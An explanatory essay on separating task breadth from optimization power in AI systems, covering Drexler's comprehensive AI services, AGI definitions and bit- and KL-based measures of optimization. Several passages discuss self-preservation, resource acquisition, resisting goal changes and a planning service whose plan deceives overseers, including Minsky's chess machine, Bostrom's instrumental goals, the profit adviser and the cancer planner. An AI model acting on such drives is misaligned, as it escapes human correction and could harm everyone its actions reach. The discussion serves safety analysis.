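# Task breadth and optimization power as separate dimensions of AI system design

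## AI services, agents and how AI systems are optimized

Task breadth is the range of tasks an artificial intelligence (AI) system covers. Optimization power is how far the system, or the process that produced it, pushes each result above what chance would give. The rarer an equally good outcome would be without optimization, the greater the power. One influential model of advanced AI replaces the single all-purpose machine with a large collection of bounded "services". Whether that model is reassuring depends partly on whether narrowing a system's tasks also limits how hard it optimizes.

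### A chess engine and a chat assistant

Stockfish is a free program that only plays chess. SPEC, which publishes standard tests of computer processors, uses it as a workload and describes how it works in *706.stockfish_r*. From the current position, the program builds a tree of possible moves and replies to a set depth, looking further along interesting lines and cutting doubtful ones short. At the end of each line, it estimates who stands better, using a small neural network if the position is close and handwritten rules if one side is clearly winning. It then outputs a score and the best line of play for both sides. It processes millions of positions a second.

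Stockfish plays chess far better than any human. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts its rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history. On the Elo scale, which turns game results into ratings, a gap of 800 points gives the stronger side an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 99 points in every 100 games. The comparison is rough because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines.

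A chat assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions on almost any subject, translates, drafts letters and writes code. It can also play chess, but not nearly as well. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested this on reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored at least 90% on the benchmark's win/loss measure against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The benchmark also used a stronger opponent, the chess engine Dragon 1 at its weakest settings. Two of the models played it at skill levels 1 to 5, which correspond to ratings of 250 to 750, roughly beginner level, and o3 continued to level 10. Newer models may well play better.

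Stockfish plays only chess, while for general-purpose models chess is a minor task among many. Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle run Game Arena, a platform that ranks general-purpose models at several games. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, the same two Google models led the rankings in chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game about bluffing and catching liars.

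One system is narrow and extremely strong, and the other is broad but fairly weak at chess. Two cases can't show whether these properties trade off, go together or are unrelated. If a company sold the assistant only as a translator, it would reduce the range of tasks but might not change how hard the system optimizes.

### Objectives, world models, training and running

An objective is the score that an optimizing process raises. It is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Stockfish can't calculate most games through to checkmate, so it searches for moves that maximize its own estimate of the position, as a proxy for winning. Developers train chat assistants partly on ratings from human judges, as a proxy for whether answers are true and useful, but a judge may like an answer that is wrong.

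A world model is a system's internal knowledge of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict the effects of actions. Stockfish's world model covers the rules of chess and a learned sense of which positions are good, but nothing about people. Jacobs notes that engines assume perfect play from both sides and ignore whether a position is psychologically difficult for the person facing it, and that young grandmasters now exploit this by choosing slightly inferior moves that a human opponent will find hard to meet. A chat assistant has learned from an enormous body of text, so its world model covers chemistry, history and human psychology, including that of chess players.

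Developers produce most current AI systems in two phases. In training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the network scores better on the objective over many examples. The trained network then does its job, usually with its parameters fixed. The engineer Eric Drexler emphasizes this separation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) because people use "intelligence" for both a child's capacity to learn and an expert's capacity to perform. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, the expert could still solve hard problems. The two abilities normally operate together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them.

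Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results. In Drexler's account, the reward is a signal that the training process uses to shape behavior, and the trained system then works without receiving any. Readers most often misunderstand this method by treating the reward as something the system wants and works for. Reinforcement learning also need not produce a system that acts in the world. Researchers have used it, for example, to design the layout of other neural networks.

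Optimization can therefore enter at two points. Training, evolution or repeated testing applies it from outside, as selection pressure, and the finished system may then do more of its own through run-time search while it works on a task. Stockfish has both a trained network and a search through millions of positions, and the search can become more powerful while the network stays the same. For example, SPEC notes that more memory for storing positions already examined makes the program stronger on average. With a plain chat model, most of the optimization behind an answer took place in training. Reasoning models add some at run time by trying out and revising lines of thought before they commit to one.

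Drexler still holds to the two-phase picture. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from his newsletter AI Prospects, he describes a frozen model as stable because it performs without modifying itself. Its parameters are stable, but its behavior can still drift if an operator gives it a file of notes that it rereads and extends from one session to the next.

### Agents and instrumental goals

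"Agent" has no sharp definition. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk that shares its title with the later report, Drexler offers a working one. A system is an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning, and interacts with the world. A self-driving car qualifies, but in his view a translation program doesn't, even if it knows everything about the world and human beings, because it only turns one string of characters into another. Stockfish is a borderline case because it plans and has a goal of sorts, but interacts with the world only by printing a move. A chat model translating a paragraph is no more an agent than the translation program, but the same model with a web browser and a week-long project plainly is one.

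Theorists of AI risk have mostly worked with an idealized agent that assigns a number, called utility, to every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Drexler points out that this began as an idealized model of human decision makers. The theorists expect trouble from goals with no natural stopping point.

In a conversation around 1990, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research and the chairman of Drexler's doctoral committee, used chess to illustrate the point. A machine given the goal of playing the best possible game of chess has a very narrow task. But more computing hardware could always help it find a slightly better move, so the goal gives it a reason to convert every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery, even without malice or any interest in anything except chess.

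The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Drexler lists the resulting goals. Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims, called instrumental goals, help with a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different final goals can be expected to pursue them. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it must continue to exist to pursue the goal, and a reason to resist having the goal changed. It also has a reason to seek greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, because each would extend what it can do.

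The argument assumes that the final goal concerns the future, and the list applies most strongly when that goal has no limit in scope or duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and seizing a data center would waste resources without helping it do that. In AI Prospects, Drexler agrees that systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals would favor acquiring resources and preserving themselves. He disputes only that highly capable systems must have such goals.

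Minsky's machine and Stockfish work on the same subject, and neither needs chemistry or poetry. Stockfish stops searching at a set depth and returns a move, but the goal of Minsky's machine doesn't include a stopping point.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In a 2019 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler criticized the habit of equating advanced AI with a powerful agent. The report collects documents he circulated online between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. Its forty short sections are loosely connected, and Drexler acknowledges in the preface that he made only a modest effort to make the terminology consistent.

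Drexler defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. For example, a self-driving car's vision component provides a service to its steering. The entry on the online forum LessWrong defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources, in bounded time. It contrasts this with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Agents can still provide services, as a self-driving car does, and Drexler treats them as one class of product among many.

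The rival picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1966 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition combines the two dimensions, requiring extreme performance and total breadth in one machine. Good added that such a machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In the versions Drexler criticizes, the agent improves by rewriting itself, and the development of new abilities is hidden inside it.

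In Drexler's model, the work of developing AI tools happens outside the tools themselves. Research and development consists of many fairly narrow technical tasks, and AI can automate them piece by piece. Suppose a hospital wants a tool that nobody has built. Some services interpret the request and ask questions, others propose designs, others build and test a candidate, and others monitor the tool in use and upgrade it. The finished tool doesn't need to contain the services that developed it. AI can also speed up AI research, so the technology can still improve at an accelerating rate, with the feedback running through the whole collection of tools. Drexler calls the limit of this process comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In the talk, he says that "comprehensive" in CAIS fills the role of "general" in AGI.

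Drexler explains how limited services could add up to general ability by treating every possible task as a point in a high-dimensional space, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor, and broader services are larger tiles. Gaps between tiles are tasks that no service yet handles. A service that builds new services is a very large tile that covers these gaps, but it responds more slowly and needs fuller instructions. To match a request to the right tile, he suggests a technique already common in machine learning, which is to represent tasks and services as vectors (lists of numbers) and measure the cosine of the angle between them. In a high-dimensional space, the cosine is close to 0 for two vectors picked at random, and a value well above 0 indicates near neighbors. Online shops already match customers' queries to products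 this way, across databases of around a billion items.

Drexler's forecast has held up in part. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits him with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of improving services and not as an inscrutable independent agent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, calls this one of Drexler's most useful insights. AI products did arrive that way, but the systems behind them look different from what Drexler's report led readers to expect. Drexler thought it would be surprising if any single network architecture proved best at Go, face recognition and translation, and he pictured broad ability as the work of many narrower parts. Specialized systems like Stockfish are still the best at their own tasks, but many of the services now on sale are one general model given different instructions.

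That makes the word "narrow" harder to use. It can describe a service's purpose even when the model behind the service contains broad knowledge. The definition of a service addresses optimization only through its limits on time and resources. Stockfish, searching to a fixed depth in a fixed amount of memory, meets the definition and outplays every human at chess, but a clumsy translation program meets it too. Drexler holds that strong optimization for a bounded task keeps a system's capabilities focused on that task, but this is a further claim that needs its own defense. Neither the definition nor the picture of tiles settles whether "narrow" implies anything about how strongly a system optimizes.

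## What makes a task or a system narrow

People who call an AI system narrow may mean its objective, its knowledge, its competence or its reach. A system has a narrow objective when its score counts only one kind of result. It has narrow knowledge when its world model covers only a small part of its surroundings, as Stockfish's covers chess positions but not chess players. It has narrow competence when it can do only a few kinds of task well. It has narrow reach when its outputs and actions can affect only a small part of the world.

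A system can be narrow in its objective, knowledge, competence or reach, and each is checked differently. The scoring rule shows how narrow the objective is. Asking the system about matters outside its job tests its knowledge, and giving it tasks outside its job tests its competence. Reach depends mostly on things outside the system, such as which files it may open, who reads its output and what they do with it, so an operator can widen it in an afternoon without changing the system's parameters.

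Stockfish is narrow on all four counts, so it gives no hint that they can come apart. Translation does.

### Broad knowledge for a bounded task

Drexler discusses two ways to limit a system's competence to a bounded job like translation. A developer can restrict what the system knows, dividing a broad job among components that each have only part of the information, or can leave its knowledge unrestricted and train it for a single task. Drexler relies on training for translation, because good general translation requires understanding human motives, cultural references, sports and technical subjects, with no obvious limit on what the system needs to know.

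His evidence is Google's translation software of the time, which Google trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs from general text without restricting the subject matter. Later, a single network learned to translate in both directions for 12 pairs of languages. It had 278 million parameters, no more than a network for one pair, yet it came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Researchers who examined its internal encodings found that sentences with the same meaning clustered together regardless of language.

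That result also shows a problem with counting tasks. One could say that the network does one task (translation), twelve, or twenty-four, and nothing inside the network determines which count is correct. Any measure of breadth depends on how finely someone divides the tasks.

Google's developers did not have to write a definition of translation, because the training data, the objective function and the limits on computing resources implied it. Drexler counts this as an advantage, since developers can focus a system without a formal specification. But it also leaves inspectors with no written boundary to check the system against.

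The example shows that a system with a narrow objective can have very broad knowledge, though Drexler leaves open how many other tasks work the same way. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in itself when developers apply it to driving cars or engineering a city's transport, but warns that a similar understanding used for "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations" could create enormous risks. The knowledge could be identical in both cases, so the difference in risk must come from the system's objective and reach.

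Drexler also writes that developers conventionally bound an objective by its purpose, its scope of action, the resources they allocate and the side effects they permit. Limiting the purpose narrows the objective, while limiting the scope of action and side effects restricts reach. Resource limits belong to the dimension of optimization power because they restrict search effort. A "bounded task" in Drexler's sense is therefore limited in optimization as well as breadth.

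### The Levels of AGI grid

The best-known attempt to rate breadth separately from quality is "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers. It defines performance as how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. Combining the two gives a grid, shown here with some of the paper's examples. The placements are approximate and date from about 2023, and general models have improved a great deal since.

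| Performance | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
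| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so a rating for English writing is relative to fluent, literate people. A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Language models therefore appear in both the general and narrow columns, as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent Narrow AI for a subset of tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives only the narrow rating, placing current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of AGI. The column depends on which tasks the rater has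 in mind, so this mistake is easy to make.

In this grid, Morris and colleagues deliberately rate "capabilities, not processes", meaning what a system can do rather than how it does it. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue and Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo share a cell, although Deep Blue relied on an enormous search guided by handwritten rules and AlphaGo on a search guided by trained networks. A program that had memorized good moves for every position would be in the same cell. A high performance rating therefore doesn't show how much search went into a result, or whether the search happened in training or at run time.

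Human skill is also an inconsistent measure. Calculator software beats everyone at arithmetic, but the grid puts it at Level 0 because it doesn't count as AI, so the rating depends partly on how a system works. A measure of optimization needs to compare a system's results with what an unoptimized process would produce on the same task.

In the grid, generality means breadth of competence. It does not depend on the system's objective, and knowledge matters only as far as it helps with tasks. A separate scale of autonomy partly covers reach. It runs from a tool that a person fully controls, through consultant and collaborator, to a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues stress that greater capability makes higher autonomy possible but does not require it. An operator may still choose to run a very capable system as a tool.

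"Levels of AGI" leaves open which tasks count toward generality, how many of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning new skills, are required. It suggests that the pass mark will be very high but probably not 100%, because individual people also perform unevenly and still count as generally intelligent.

### Newer definitions of generality

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI when it does at least as well as a well-educated adult across the whole range of mental abilities. The paper bases its tasks on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test scores and that shapes most modern IQ tests. It draws ten abilities from the theory, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each one 10% of the total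 score.

On this scale, two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, scored 27% and 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". They add that users can mistake a workaround for breadth. For example, programmers may put a whole codebase into a model's prompt so that its working memory makes up for the long-term memory it lacks.

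Each ability is worth at most ten points. A system that proves theorems no mathematician can prove gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that matches an educated adult. Stockfish would get almost nothing despite its strength, since chess isn't among the abilities. The total therefore measures breadth of competence up to a fixed standard and doesn't measure strength beyond it.

A total score can also hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain at once. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0% because one of the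 scores is zero.

Weights matter as well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but computes generality as

G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score).

If sensorimotor skill counts for half the marks, an assistant without it can score at most half, however well it reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills out, so the same assistant loses no marks for lacking them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of AGI, credits the psychometric approach with a precise standard of comparison. But it separates the underlying theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests and certify a pass, and it asks for those decisions to be disclosed. That seems right, because the theory, though well established,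 doesn't determine how much motor skills should count toward the total.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard of generality. It argues that evolution fitted people to a limited range of tasks, which they mistake for generality because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, it argues, is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that people have finite time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but most possible problems are of no interest to anyone, so failing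 at them is a weak reason to call people narrow.

The paper's case for specialized AI rests partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. The paper also argues that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This argument proves little, because the tasks people want done are finite in number and overlap. The paper accepts that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure and hurt when they compete for the network's capacity. Google's translator lost only a little translation quality by covering 12 language pairs at once. Chess and translation share much less, and Stockfish still plays chess far better than the general models.

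The paper more usefully sorts definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The goal it proposes is superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do and can also do tasks that humans can't. The natural measure of progress is then how quickly the system learns a new task. On this view, any description of a system's competence should include a date. A frozen Go engine will have the same skills next year, but an agent that keeps notes on what worked may become much less narrow within days.

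### Four harder cases

The four meanings are worth having only if they sort real systems better than the single word does.

| System | Objective | Knowledge | Competence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | narrow | narrow | narrow | narrow |
| Protein-structure predictor | narrow | narrow | narrow | narrow directly, wide through its users |
| Coding agent with one ticket | narrow | wide | wide | depends on its permissions |
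| Adviser told to raise a firm's profit | narrow (one number) | wide | wide | wide |

A Go program seems easy to classify as narrow, but strong optimization makes some people doubt that. In a comment on Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report, ESRogs asked whether AlphaZero, if its developers kept training it on Go, would eventually decide to break out into the physical world to get more computing power. ESRogs thought it could become enormously better than any human without that happening. Even if a bizarre sequence of moves could exploit a bug in the program, it would probably cause a crash long before an escape. AlphaZero's knowledge is limited to the game, which helps explain why its reach is too.

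AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and predicts its three-dimensional shape. Morris and colleagues rate it superhuman at this one task. Its only direct effect is to produce a file of coordinates, but biologists may use that file to choose experiments or design drugs. Its reach is wide only if one counts effects that depend on people's decisions. Counting them seems sensible if one also considers how far the system can steer those people. AlphaFold has no model of the biologists who use it and can't choose its predictions to influence them.

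A ticket is a written request for one change to a program, such as repairing a login page. The job is small and has a clear finish, but the agent that does it usually runs on a general language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. A ticket narrows such a model's objective but not its knowledge or competence, so the agent brings many capabilities the job doesn't need. The harm it could do then depends on its access. If it has only a copy of the code and no network connection, the worst it can do is spoil the copy. With passwords for the live servers, the same model working on the same ticket could take down the company's website or read its customers' records.

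The adviser's objective is as simple to state as a chess engine's, since each is a single number to increase. But almost anything can affect profit, including wages, safety spending, tax law and a competitor's reputation, and the score reflects these only through their effect on profit. In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo expects competition to produce systems like this. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the firm has little reason to keep them. He expects companies to consolidate their narrow AIs into one system that makes decisions, perhaps with an unbounded goal like "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

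Keeping the system as an adviser helps only as long as people sometimes reject its advice. Drexler offers a partial remedy, which is to score advice by the profit that would follow if the board accepted it. If developers instead score it by the profit that actually follows, the system gains by making its advice persuasive, or even manipulative. Drexler's method removes that one incentive to influence the board's judgment, but the plan the system recommends can still affect everyone the firm deals with.

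### Whether "service" is a clear category

Ngo also worries that Drexler has replaced the fuzzy idea of AGI with a fuzzy idea of a service, which makes sense for today's systems but may not for much more powerful ones. Drexler's model depends on each service performing a specific, known task. If any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the combination would be as unsafe as any other general agent.

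In the discussion under Ngo's post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, argued that "AGI" was fairly crisp compared with "service", since it meant something that approximates a maximizer of expected utility. "Service", he said, covers everything from image classifiers to strategic planners and AI researchers, and the later examples are hard to separate from AGI. Ngo answered that an AGI might maximize utility, but that this isn't part of the definition. Shah, who had written the summary of Drexler's report, objected that the maximizer definition is empty if taken literally, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Even a pocket calculator could be described that way, though the description would be useless. He granted that "AGI agent" was somewhat crisper than "service", but not by much, and Dai admitted that he had oversimplified.

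"Service" is still a vague term even if the rival term is vague too. An argument that a system is safe because it is a service works only if the word excludes something dangerous. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Dai raised a possible counterexample, a plan-making service that somebody asks for a plan to cure cancer. He asked why the service being bounded would prevent a plan that involves human extinction and deceiving anyone who might interfere.

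Shah replied that the dangerous aims would then belong to the plan, not to the service that wrote it. He felt this made the problem easier to address, because people could inspect the plan or ask for a pragmatic reading of the request, but he admitted he couldn't really say why. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, doubted that Drexler would accept "cure cancer" as a bounded goal and thought he would want people to break it into narrower tasks. After rereading the report, McCluskey concluded that Drexler would let senior decision makers use a powerful planning service but restrict who else had access. Shah maintained that a plan maker meets the definition as he understood it, because its result, resources and time are all bounded.

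Careful readers of the same document couldn't agree on whether one of the most dangerous cases fell inside the category. The meaning of "bounded" was also unclear. In the comments on his own post, Ngo asked whether a service would seize extra resources if it saw that they would help with its bounded job. Shah said that it would, and that the hope was that there would be no way to seize and use a great many resources within the limit. He meant a limit on time rather than a cap on the score. Such a limit protects people only while a system can't do much harm before the deadline, so it gives less protection as systems get faster.

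A safety argument is better if it states a system's limits one by one instead of classifying the system as narrow or broad: what it is scored on, what it knows, what else it can do, what it can affect, and how much time and computing power it may use. By this description, the cancer planner works to a deadline and returns a single document, but it has very broad knowledge and competence, and its plan could affect everyone alive. Dai, Shah and McCluskey could all accept that description and still disagree about whether the planner is safe.

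## How optimization power is measured

Several measures compare a result with an unoptimized baseline, and they can give different numbers for the same system.

### Yudkowsky's bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, proposed the best-known measure in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a baseline probability for each outcome in the absence of optimization. If there are finitely many outcomes, the baseline can treat them as equally likely.

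To score a result, first find its place in the ranking. Then add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high, including the result itself. Finally, take minus the base-2 logarithm of that total. For an outcome x and a baseline p,

OP(x) = −log₂ p(outcomes at least as good as x).

Optimization power is measured in bits, as −log₂ of the share of baseline outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. With eight equally likely outcomes, the best scores −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits and the second best scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The worst scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good. An outcome that chance would match or beat one time in a million scores 19.9 bits. Each additional bit halves the share.

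Yudkowsky used logarithms because the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved can be extremely small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. Logarithms also make the scores of independent tasks add up. If a system reaches the top quarter on one task (2 bits) and the top eighth on an unrelated one (3 bits), the chance of doing both at random is 1 in 32, which is 5 bits.

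The score depends on the baseline. Suppose a chess position allows 32 legal moves and an engine finds the best one. The engine scores 5 bits compared with a player who moves at random, but only 1 bit compared with grandmasters, half of whom would find the same move. Yudkowsky thinks people often use their own ability as the baseline without noticing, so they give no credit for solutions that look obvious to a human. He gives this as one reason why people say that AI has made no progress.

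He also describes the score as how surprising the result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present, so he treats highly optimized results as strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter pointed out that a surprising result isn't always evidence of an optimizer. If any optimizer in some setting would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces results that good only once in 1,024 tries. The bit score is therefore better for measuring the amount of optimization than for detecting an optimizer.

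Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The bit score doesn't measure breadth ("cross-domain") or use of resources ("efficient"). He also accepted that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to reason with.

### The best of n samples

Optimization power is simple enough to calculate in best-of-n sampling, where a language model answers the same prompt n times, a scoring program rates each answer, and the user sees only the top-rated one. The scoring program is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The baseline is a single ordinary answer from the model.

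On average, the best of n samples lands in the top 1/(n + 1) of the baseline. For 1,000 samples, that is about the top thousandth, or just under 10 bits. Each additional bit requires twice as many samples, so taking a thousand times as many only doubles the score, to nearly 20 bits for 1,000,000 samples.

These are round figures, and actual results vary with luck. The chance that all 1,000 samples miss the top thousandth is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The average score over many runs is 10.8 bits, a little above the round figure, because very lucky runs count heavily on a logarithmic scale. A single answer, with no selection, averages 1.4 bits when the outcomes are fine-grained, so an unoptimized process doesn't score zero.

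### Relative entropy from the baseline

Machine learning researchers usually measure the same thing with relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output of the optimized process, take the ratio between its probability under that process and its probability under the baseline. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of that ratio over the optimized process's outputs:

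KL = average of ln(optimized probability / baseline probability).

When optimization power is calculated with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats the number of nats as the amount of optimization applied.

For best-of-n sampling, the calculation is short. Give each possible answer a position u between 0 and 1 according to the share of the baseline that it beats. The chance that all n samples fall below u is uⁿ, so the best of them is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as an ordinary answer to land at u. The average logarithm of that ratio is

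ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For n = 1,000, this comes to 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or about 8.5 bits.

| Samples (n) | Approximate Yudkowsky score, log₂ n (bits) | Relative entropy (nats) | Relative entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 6.0 | 3.17 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.00 | 14.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 12.82 | 18.5 |

The two measures differ because Yudkowsky's score counts every baseline outcome that is at least as good, while relative entropy compares how likely the two processes are to produce the same output. They agree for a process that samples until an answer falls in the top thousandth. That process makes every answer in the top thousandth 1,000 times as likely as before, so its relative entropy is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A quantilizer, a proposed safer design that samples from the best fraction of a baseline, has this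 form. Best-of-1,000 has no sharp cutoff. It makes the very best answer 1,000 times as likely, but an answer at the edge of the top thousandth only about 368 times as likely, and it sometimes returns something worse. Its relative entropy is therefore about 1.44 bits lower than log₂ 1,000, and the gap stays about that size as n grows.

Researchers often treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper limit. In the paper's example, a model can give just two answers, each with probability 1/2, and one of them is better. With 1,000 samples, the better answer is almost certain to turn up, so its probability rises from 1/2 to almost 1. The relative entropy is therefore 1 bit and can't exceed that with any number of samples, but the formula gives 8.5 bits. Yudkowsky's score for the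 better answer is also 1 bit. Beirami and colleagues find the formula accurate when the samples are unlikely to repeat. With 1,000 samples, that requires every answer to have a probability far below one in a million, which is easily true of long essays but not of answers to yes-or-no questions.

Relative entropy is also one of several ways to compare two distributions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits for others. If the comparison is reversed, so that the average is taken over the baseline's outputs, the limit for n = 1,000 is n − 1 − ln n, or 992 nats. This limit is so large because best-of-1,000 would almost never return a mediocre answer, while the baseline often does. A measurement of optimization in nats therefore means little without the divergence and its direction.

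Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that relative entropy gives clean trends within one method but shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. They studied overoptimization of a reward model using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning on models from the GPT-3 series. Reinforcement learning used far more relative entropy for the same improvement. With best-of-n, relative entropy grows roughly with the logarithm of n. With reinforcement learning, each step changes the model that the previous step produced, and relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of those changes add to the total without affecting the reward model's score or the quality of the answers, while a very small change in the right place can alter a model's behavior considerably.

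### Objections to the bit score

Yudkowsky's score is unaffected by changes that don't affect the ranking, but one problem is that it depends on the set of possible outcomes. Suppose a program is meant to print the smallest number it can, and it prints zero. If the printer has room for ten digits, zero is one of 10¹⁰ outcomes and scores 33 bits. If the printer has room for twenty digits, the same zero scores 66 bits, although the program has done nothing more.

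The baseline is also hard to define. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviews several measures, one reader noted that someone who knows exactly how a program works can predict its output. The output is then unsurprising, so the program no longer seems to be an optimizer. The best reply is that the baseline should describe the world without the program. If a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy by itself, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits, even if its owner is certain that it will succeed. The owner could check the baseline by setting up the same messy room twice and leaving the robot out of one setup.

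That works for rooms and language models, which anyone can sample again, but not for a company's strategy or a national election, which happen only once. Another reader argued that finding the correct default is the whole problem, since it has to account for why a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A score in bits is therefore informative only if its baseline is stated, and scores are comparable only if they share a baseline and a set of outcomes.

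A second dispute is about whether the measure should count resources. One commenter complained to Yudkowsky that his formula doesn't count trials, or how many of them have to run one after another. A critic raised the same objection under *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, saying that exhaustive search, which tries every option, would get the highest possible score. Armstrong answered that resource limits show up in the outcome. He gave the example of an AI that someone is going to smash in a year. If its exhaustive search hasn't finished by then, it achieves nothing and scores zero. He accepted that the score then applies to a particular installation, with its hardware and available time, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

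Even with resources fixed, problems whose solutions get equal scores can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, one problem might be to find the number that must be added to x to make z, and another to find a combination of true and false values that makes a long logical formula true. If only one candidate in 2³⁰⁰ is correct in each case, both solutions score 300 bits, because a random guess is equally unlikely to be right. A few lines of code can do the subtraction, but no known method solves every logical problem of that size in a reasonable time. A commenter used this comparison to argue that we can learn little about a program's sophistication from the odds of succeeding by chance.

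Armstrong's own objection was that the score measures how hard a solution is to find by luck, not how good it is. If an AI's solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one but is only slightly better, he wrote, it is no reason for fear. Some readers replied that the problem, not the measure, is responsible for this. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the maximum value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits hardly help. A bit score therefore can't indicate how much is at stake unless one also knows how quickly value rises toward the top of the ranking.

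### Attempts to repair the measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends Yudkowsky's score to actions with uncertain results by averaging the number of bits over an action's possible outcomes. It then tries to use utilities to include how much better one outcome is than another. A utility function, like a temperature scale, has an arbitrary zero and unit, so shifting or stretching the scale must not change a sound measure.

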